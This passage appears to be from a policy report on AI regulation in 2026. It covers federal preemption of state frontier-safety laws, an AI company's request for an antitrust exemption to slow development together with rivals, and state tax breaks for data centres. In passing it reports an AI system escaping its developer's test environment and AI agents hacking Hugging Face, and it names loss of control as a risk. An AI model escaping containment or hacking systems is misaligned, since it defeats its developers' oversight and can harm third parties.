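Under the plan, states would still stop at roughly the point they have reached. Lehane warned that they risked "policy creep" without "discipline", and said they should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage significant national security risks. He encouraged them to keep experimenting on other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed and that those that became law mirrored what the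 industry already did. A national standard copied from those laws would preserve the results of earlier lobbying, including New York's removal of a release ban.

Reverse federalism leaves states with their full power, unlike preemption, so a legislature that disagrees with Lehane can ignore him. OpenAI also treated its own list as open to change, since it asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring during training.

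### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually start with cost. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. If adapting its safety paperwork cost a developer $300,000 a year for each state with its own version, three states would cost $900,000, less than 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the states' fuller duties begin. Fifty states would cost $15 million, or 3%. At that rate, the present patchwork is cheap for frontier developers, and the worry is mainly that many more states could adopt their own versions.

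Cost also depends on whether the laws conflict or merely differ. If one state wants a report within 15 days and another within three, a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within three days. Obsolete asked Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, for examples of state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. He pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Different definitions mean more work for lawyers, but they do not make compliance impossible.

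A better argument for preemption is that one state's laws can affect people who have no vote there. California's market is so large that its rules affect what companies offer everywhere, including in Ohio. Some conservatives made a version of this argument when they complained that liberal states could impose their values on the rest of the country.

The best reason for a federal law may be national security and federal testers' access to classified information. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) adds that Illinois cannot design a technical auditing system for out-of-state companies as well as the Commerce Department could. Under Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licences, and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock describes xAI's framework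 under California's SB 53 as "barebones", and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

But these are reasons to add a federal law, and only the arguments about cost and California's influence require Congress to override stricter state laws. A federal expert can test a model's ability to design weapons while New York still receives incident reports.

Opponents of preemption also doubt that Congress will act. State senator Scott Wiener recalled that companies had warned of a patchwork of state laws before California passed its privacy law in 2018. Six years later, Congress still had not passed a national privacy law. He accused some companies of telling states to leave the matter to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act. If a federal law bars states from setting stricter rules and its own rules prove too weak, states must wait for Congress to strengthen them.

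### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, and Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her that a bill was needed.

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, report incidents and hire licensed outside reviewers. The reviewers would have judged whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which goes beyond the Illinois audit. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, adds that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million, and let state attorneys general help enforce the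 law.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The draft would have weakened two other Californian laws. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have exempted smaller developers and open-source projects. The other requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate, and the draft would have replaced part of that law with voluntary standards.

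It was unclear how many other state laws the draft would preempt. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect, regardless of its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. (No federal preemption clause applied to the pork law that the court upheld in 2023.) A state law on chatbots for children might similarly be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

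The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor of state laws "into a federal ceiling".

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. His main concern was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. The three-year limit offered some protection, but three years is a long time in AI. Bullock would have accepted a bill that overrode state duties only where it replaced them with federal ones.

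Bullock also warned that without a statute, officials would keep improvising under laws written for other purposes, and the companies affected would get no fair procedure. On June 12, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause and introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July, the same week that news broke of an AI system escaping its developer's test environment. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

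| Provision | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate model development | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Outside review of whether precautions are adequate | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
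| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | No provision |

The bill expressly preserves general laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for children and rules on what states buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. According to Trahan's office, the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

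Companies would lose some state duties but take on stricter federal ones. All developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. Developers in a middle tier, which starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to write a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. A laboratory that meets the spending threshold and earns $60 million a year would therefore have to publish a framework, though the three state laws would exempt it.

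The bill also corrects the state laws' narrow definition of an incident. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control over a model. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within three days.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would give its greatest new power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has a comparable power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Orders could cover training and internal use as well as public release, and a company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

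Developers would get some protection in return. The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did with Fable 5. That is fairer to companies, but it would leave the government with no fallback if the secretary refused to act.

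The preemption clause is still broader than the federal duties in one respect. It stops states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving AI models of any size, while the federal duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. If a smaller model escaped its developer's control, neither the states nor the federal government could require a report under an AI-specific law. This gap might grow, because according to the sponsors' summary, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, and the summary mentions no power to lower them.

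Another weakness is that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. If companies sued and judges struck down the disclosure rules as compelled speech, the ban on state rules could survive alone, with no end date. That would recreate the moratorium for the subjects that matter most to frontier safety. Adding a sentence to the bill could prevent this by ending the preemption of any state duty whose federal counterpart a court has blocked.

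Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three subjects the bill would bar states from regulating, but employees in Washington State or Texas would gain no such protections.

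### The Senate draft and the new Congress

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a broader duty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws.

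A duty of care and a power to stop releases are close to provisions in California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and the original RAISE Act, which was rewritten without them. Industry groups had fought both bills, partly by arguing that the federal government should handle such matters. Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the federal terms and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. They had published no text when Reuters reported the terms, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the override of state laws would be limited to the subjects of the new duties or cover far more.

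Democrats won control of the House of Representatives in the November midterm elections. On November 19, Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reports. The federal duties would apply in every state, and California and New York could still pass stricter laws.

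Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, which is hard when each is stricter on a different point. Suppose a state requires incident reports within one day, but only when somebody has been injured, while the federal law allows three days but covers every theft of a model's weights. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by requiring that individual duties be compared instead of whole laws. A developer would then report incidents that injure someone within one day and all other thefts of weights within three.

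If federal law set only a floor, companies would lose much of what they wanted from preemption, because states could keep adding requirements. Companies might still prefer a floor to the current system if most states accepted the federal rules and stopped writing their own. It is unclear whether Obernolte and other Republicans will accept the change, and President Trump, who can veto any bill, has consistently sought to limit state AI laws.

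As of early December 2026, the three frontier safety laws remain on the books. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress arrives on January 3, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. So far, the companies' campaign has contributed to one state rewriting a discrimination law, but federal preemption has not removed any duties from the frontier laws.

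## The request for an antitrust exemption to slow AI development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that rival AI companies could discuss slowing down together. Most exemptions that companies seek would let them do less about safety. Because Amodei wanted this one so that they could do more, it is harder to judge than a liability shield or a ban on state laws. Antitrust law may be stopping the largest developers from being more careful, but it also stops them from agreeing not to compete, and a single agreement could both make AI safer and protect its members from competition.

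### What rivals may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies lose, however good their reasons were. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

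*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause risks the harsher treatment because companies that agree to stop developing and releasing models are agreeing to limit output. A court might still apply the more lenient rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned a limit on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. But the NCAA lost, and AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything.

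Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. An engineers' association once banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would similarly argue that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

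The legal risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should then pause similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of their scheme with a pause required by law.

| Form of the pause | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
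|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal pact | All promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal mandate | All obey the same law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

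Firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating make a pause more credible, but they are also the best evidence of an agreement.

### From a joint pause to a "narrow waiver"

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. According to Felstead, the essay argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The institute planned several months of talks with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies about how to coordinate. That month, Amodei called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

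On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Its more than 1,200 signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the request to a growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no company could risk going first. The signatories wanted an international framework backed by Washington, which is different from permission for companies to make a private deal.

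Amodei's request came on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
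2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He described some of the coordination in the second step as "legally challenging". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes him as saying that the government would not have to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might not cover the second step itself, because developers would be agreeing to limit their rate of progress as well as talking.

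OpenAI did not join the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said the company saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably to the essay, but a favourable response is not a request for an exemption. Anthropic is therefore the only named company that can be tied to a request. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes more than one AI company approaching Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption.

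### The exemption in the defence bill

Some members of Congress had already drafted an exemption. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed one in the House in June. On July 13 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. It would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies:

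- Sharing: they could exchange information or help in good faith to deal with a listed security risk.
- Slowing down: they could exchange information or help to coordinate a delay or limit on AI development, training, testing or release, after notifying the attorney general in writing.

The listed risks include help with building weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, and theft or misuse by hostile states. A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any purpose other than safety was insubstantial. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pact that was made in bad faith or was unreasonably anticompetitive.

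These are serious limits, but the section on slowing down has several weaknesses. The companies would have to give notice of a pact, but they would not need approval or have to wait before acting on it. The notice would be confidential, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn of the pact. The amendment expressly denies protection to price-fixing, market division and boycotts, but only in the section on sharing. For a pact to delay models, only the "exclusive purpose" test would rule out such conduct.

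The wording even covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation". A sensible reason for this is that some tests may be too dangerous to run, and the Hugging Face hack began in a test environment. But companies could also use the clause to agree on fewer safety tests, and the public would not see their explanation.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the bill still contains the exemption. The Senate received the Schiff–Banks amendment in July but did not vote on it that day. Negotiators were still working on the bill in mid-November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) covered a dispute over another of its provisions.

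### The government's reply and the lawsuit

The Trump administration's first public reaction came from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. On September 15 he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline.

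President Trump rejected the calls for regulation but announced an AI task force. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

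The plaintiffs have a plausible theory of harm, because companies that compete to improve their products usually give customers more for the same price. Proving an agreement is harder. The plaintiffs rely largely on public statements, namely Amodei's essay, the other executives' replies that same day and the July staff letter. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors' parallel behaviour is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Several executives can say publicly that a slowdown would be good without having promised one another anything. No ruling in the case had been widely reported by early December 2026.

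### Would rivals slow down if everyone did?

The argument for an exemption has three premises: developers would slow down if their rivals did too, antitrust law deters them from agreeing to do so, and no existing legal route solves the problem.

The first premise describes a common trap. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause. The values below, in billions of dollars, combine each company's profit with what it would pay to make a disaster less likely.

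| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 4, B gets 16 |
| A continues | A gets 16, B gets 4 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A and B each do better by continuing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 10 each, although both would prefer the 12 they could get by pausing together. An agreement could help, but only if each can check on the other, because a company that secretly continues while the other pauses gets 16. An exemption makes the agreement legal but doesn't give the companies a way to check compliance. Amodei's first step, the outside evaluators, is meant to provide one.

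There is some evidence that real developers see things this way. Anthropic made its June offer conditional on verification, and the staff letter described intense pressure not to slow down alone. But public support for a slowdown commits developers to little. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, and no lab paused. A slowdown also benefits leading developers more, since it tends to preserve the existing ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a race but points out that Anthropic was winning it.

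The pact would also have to cover enough of the frontier labs. Felstead quotes Anthropic's condition that labs in several countries stop together, but an American exemption would not bind a Chinese developer. It also would not protect American companies from European antitrust law, which expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development but allows exceptions for some beneficial ones.

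### How much does antitrust law deter?

Companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the damage they caused. If the joint pause in the example costs subscribers $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion, or $3 billion each. Pausing together is worth $2 billion more to each company than racing, so a company would refuse the pact if it thought its chance of losing in court was above two-thirds. It would probably expect a higher chance than that if judges treated the pact as illegal per se, but perhaps a lower one under the rule of reason. Even companies that expect to win might not want years of litigation, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials think.

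This makes the second premise fairly strong for a formal pact, and the September lawsuit, filed before anyone had signed one, makes it stronger. The premise is much weaker for other kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that legal risk may also discourage joint safety testing and information sharing. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results without an exemption. The companies can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, because courts have long protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust liability.

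### The routes that already exist

Lawyers object most to the third premise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards and justified them as safety measures. Another worried that agencies and courts would start weighing harm to competition against other goals, which they are not qualified to do and which *Professional Engineers* may forbid.

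Several of the experts suggested business review letters. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. The agencies can respond quickly when they want to. In 2020, both promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days. A letter also addresses a specific plan, while Congress has to write an exemption for plans it has not seen.

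But a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or states, and private plaintiffs brought the September suit. A letter would probably be enough for shared testing, where the risk of losing is small anyway, but a cautious company would want more before joining a pact that could lead to billions of dollars in damages. The agencies could improve the company's chances by stating in general guidance that they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason, as an earlier article in Lawfare proposed. They withdrew their previous guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones.

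The Defense Production Act offers another, little-known route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the president sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress wrote it mainly to increase production, so using it to slow production would stretch its purpose, and it requires a president who wants the agreement.

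A government mandate is the best answer to the request. If Congress required every developer to stop when its models reached a dangerous capability, the companies would not need an agreement, and a rival that refused to join one would still have to stop. In June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It has since become somewhat more plausible, because the FRONTIER Act and the Senate's draft would both let the government stop a dangerous model. Neither is law, and a power to stop one model is narrower than a rule on how fast the whole industry may develop AI.

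The third premise therefore holds only for a binding private pact, and only while Congress does not act. The public evidence does not support the claim in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) that the request for an exemption is a ruse. Amodei asked for outside evaluators and stricter laws along with the exemption, and Anthropic accepted the evaluators without getting the exemption.

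Ferguson's objection is more specific, but it applies only to some pacts. If four leading companies limit only themselves, a start-up gains time to catch up. The pact endangers newcomers if the four also set standards that only large companies can afford, persuade the government to impose them on everyone, or refuse to deal with outsiders. An exemption could forbid such refusals. The standards and the lobbying would need separate scrutiny, because companies can lobby for burdensome rules with or without an exemption.

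### The cybersecurity precedent

Congress has already exempted one kind of security cooperation from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks and defences, and help one another prevent or respond to attacks. The antitrust agencies had said a year earlier that such exchanges were unlikely to break the law, so the act mostly confirmed existing guidance and reassured lawyers. Congress authorized the act only for limited periods, and MeriTalk reported that a temporary extension was due to expire on January 30, 2026.

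The Schiff–Banks amendment borrows definitions from the 2015 law, and its section on sharing information is a reasonable extension of that law. A developer that discovers a way that models can escape from a test environment should be able to warn its competitors the same day, and sharing that warning leaves them all free to compete on everything else.

The 2015 law is a precedent for only half of the amendment. It does not support the half about delay, which also has no end date. When banks share the details of a cyberattack, they can each offer their customers a safer service at once, but when AI developers delay a model, customers get it later or not at all. The 2015 law also does not protect exchanges of customer lists or of information about future competitive plans, and the amendment leaves out both restrictions. The second would be difficult to keep for a pact to slow down, because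 companies cannot coordinate a delay without telling one another what they plan to release.

### The proposals of November and December

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, a less favourable view of pauses than the one in Anthropic's June essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. A company needs no antitrust exemption to delay its own training or to lobby for a law.

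OpenAI moved in the other direction on the same day. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he shared Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

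Publishing figures is low-risk if each company decides to do it alone. An agreed ceiling would be closer to the formal pact in Felstead's comparison, because the companies would be limiting the quality of the products they compete to sell. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. That may be true of its first steps towards safety, but it is doubtful for a binding limit on capability.

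### When an exemption would add oversight

No US law requires developers to get outside approval before training or releasing a more capable model. A well-designed antitrust exemption could partly fill that gap, because companies that wanted its protection would have to let the government examine their plans. The Schiff–Banks amendment would need several changes to do this, because it gives the government little more than a notice.

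| Question | Schiff–Banks amendment | A version that adds oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The companies, after giving notice | The antitrust agencies approve the pact, with advice from technical experts |
| What starts and ends the slowdown? | The notice describes the risk and the scope | The pact names a measurable danger and the evidence that would lift the limit |
| Who checks compliance? | No outside inspector | Independent evaluators who can report directly to the government |
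| What happens to outsiders? | The bans on boycotts and market division cover only information sharing | The same bans cover slowdowns, and the pact binds only its members |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing from the notice | A summary with the members, the limits and the reasons |
| When does it expire? | No end date | After a year, unless the agencies renew it on new evidence |

Requiring approval in advance matters most, because a company then has to produce evidence to persuade an official. Under the amendment, the attorney general has to find a reason to object instead. A missed deadline should not count as approval of a pact, although it would count as approval by the financial regulators under the proposed AI sandboxes. Waiting for approval is a drawback in an emergency, so companies could start a short pause at once, for perhaps 30 days, while the agencies considered a longer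 one.

An exemption should also leave the companies' other duties unchanged. A member of an approved pact should still report incidents to the states and face the same lawsuits if its model hurts someone. Otherwise, a promise to slow down would shield the company from liability. Congress could write the exemption to expire when a law that slows every developer takes effect, since such a law would remove most of the need for a private pact.

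## Tax exemptions for data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are warehouses full of servers. Most American states exempt large data centres from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption does not relax any safety rule, but the states competing for data centres also write AI laws, so the competition could give companies influence over those laws as well as over taxes.

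### How the exemption works

Under a state sales tax, the final buyer of most goods pays a few per cent of the price. A matching "use tax" covers goods the buyer brings in from another state, so a company cannot avoid the tax by ordering its servers elsewhere. Virginia's data-centre exemption removes both taxes from servers, network hardware, cooling equipment and backup generators. Texas also waives its 6.25% tax on the electricity a qualifying data centre uses.

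Equipment accounts for 68% of what data centre companies invest in Virginia, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). Companies typically replace their servers every five years, and the tax exemption applies to each replacement.

Suppose a company builds a $10 billion campus with 150 permanent jobs in a state with a 6% sales tax. Servers make up 60% of the cost. If the company replaces them every five years at the same price, it buys four sets in 20 years.

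| | Spending on servers | Tax forgone | Tax forgone per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | $6 billion | $360 million | $2.4 million |
| Four sets over 20 years | $24 billion | $1.44 billion | $9.6 million |

Over 20 years, the state forgoes $480,000 in tax per job per year, almost five times the average pay of data centre workers in Virginia, which JLARC puts at about $100,000. If the company kept its servers for seven years, it would buy only three sets, and the total tax forgone would fall to $1.08 billion.

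These sums are losses to the state only if the company would have built the campus there anyway. If the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the state loses nothing by waiving the tax and gains revenue from other taxes and a year or more of construction work.

Supporters also argue that sales tax should fall on consumers, not on a company's equipment, because the company passes the tax on in its prices and customers may then pay sales tax on those higher prices. The Reason Foundation defends the exemption in *Texas' data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) and says the best tax policy is "consistently applied to all economic activity". By that standard, the exemption should not depend on size. But Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, so a small company with its own server room still pays the tax.

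### What states give up

Virginia has the most detailed official figures. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the companies' savings at $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025, up from $1.29 billion a year earlier. The companies added 1,610 jobs in 2025, so the state and its localities gave up about $1.2 million for each new job. The Texas Tribune (2026) obtained the Comptroller's estimates for Texas in April. Georgia's figure comes from AutoInformed's summary of a report by Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks business subsidies and is the exemptions' main critic. Washington's comes from the state's legislative auditors, as cited in Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026).

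| State | Sales tax forgone | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 | State and local tax, as reported by the companies |
| Texas | At least $1.3 billion in fiscal 2026 | State tax, probably an underestimate |
| Georgia | $2.5 billion projected for fiscal 2026 | The state's projection, after an increase of 664% |
| Washington | $42.4 million over three years | Three counties in the Seattle area |

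Legislators had expected to give up far less revenue. When Virginia renewed its exemption in 2016, the forecast for 2021 was $56.6 million, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group. The 2025 figure is about 34 times as high. *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026) notes that Texas analysts had predicted "no significant fiscal impact". A yearly cap on the total would have limited the revenue lost through a bad forecast, though nobody could have been expected to foresee the AI boom in 2013.

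Texas also knows little about what it gets in return. A company can claim the exemption at once and has five years to meet its promises on jobs and investment. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of its 138 qualifying data centres and found six in breach. At least four of the six had not created the required number of jobs, which is only 20 at a smaller site and 40 at a larger one. Companies in breach must repay the tax.

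Good Jobs First found that 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data centre tax exemptions, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). The group had already warned about the exemptions' effect on state budgets in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025).

### How companies play states against each other

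The threat to build elsewhere is more believable here than in the fight over SB 1047, because a company that has not started construction can move a planned campus at little cost and still serve the same customers over the internet. JLARC notes that data centres for training AI models do not need to be near population centres, which gives companies even more sites to choose from.

In 2016, Utah officials backed out of a 20-year, $260 million subsidy deal with Facebook, and the company went to New Mexico instead (Common Dreams, 2016). Two years later, Facebook agreed to build in another Utah town, again with tax breaks. A state that backs out of one deal may therefore get a chance at another, though the new deal will not necessarily cost less.

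Companies also press for longer exemptions. Virginia's expires in 2035, and company representatives unanimously told JLARC that letting it lapse would make it harder for the state to attract new data centres and keep existing ones. Companies compare costs over 15 to 20 years, so they want an extension long before the deadline. In 2023, as Amazon planned a $35 billion expansion, Virginia agreed to extend the exemption to 2040 or 2050 for companies that invest enough. Companies do not have to explicitly threaten to build elsewhere, because legislators know that every neighbouring state has an exemption too.

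Large companies can usually meet the minimum terms for an exemption with a project they already want to build. Virginia normally requires $150 million of investment and 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average. A $10 billion campus would meet both conditions without difficulty.

Confidentiality makes it harder for states to bargain. Common Dreams described companies negotiating under code names, so that legislators voted on subsidies without knowing who would receive them. Virginia's tax department is not allowed to publish figures that could identify a company, and the Texas Comptroller rejected The Texas Tribune's request for each site's tax savings. Secrecy is reasonable while a company is buying land, because sellers would raise their prices if they knew the buyer was a company like Google, but that reason no longer applies once construction begins.

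### Do exemptions change where companies build?

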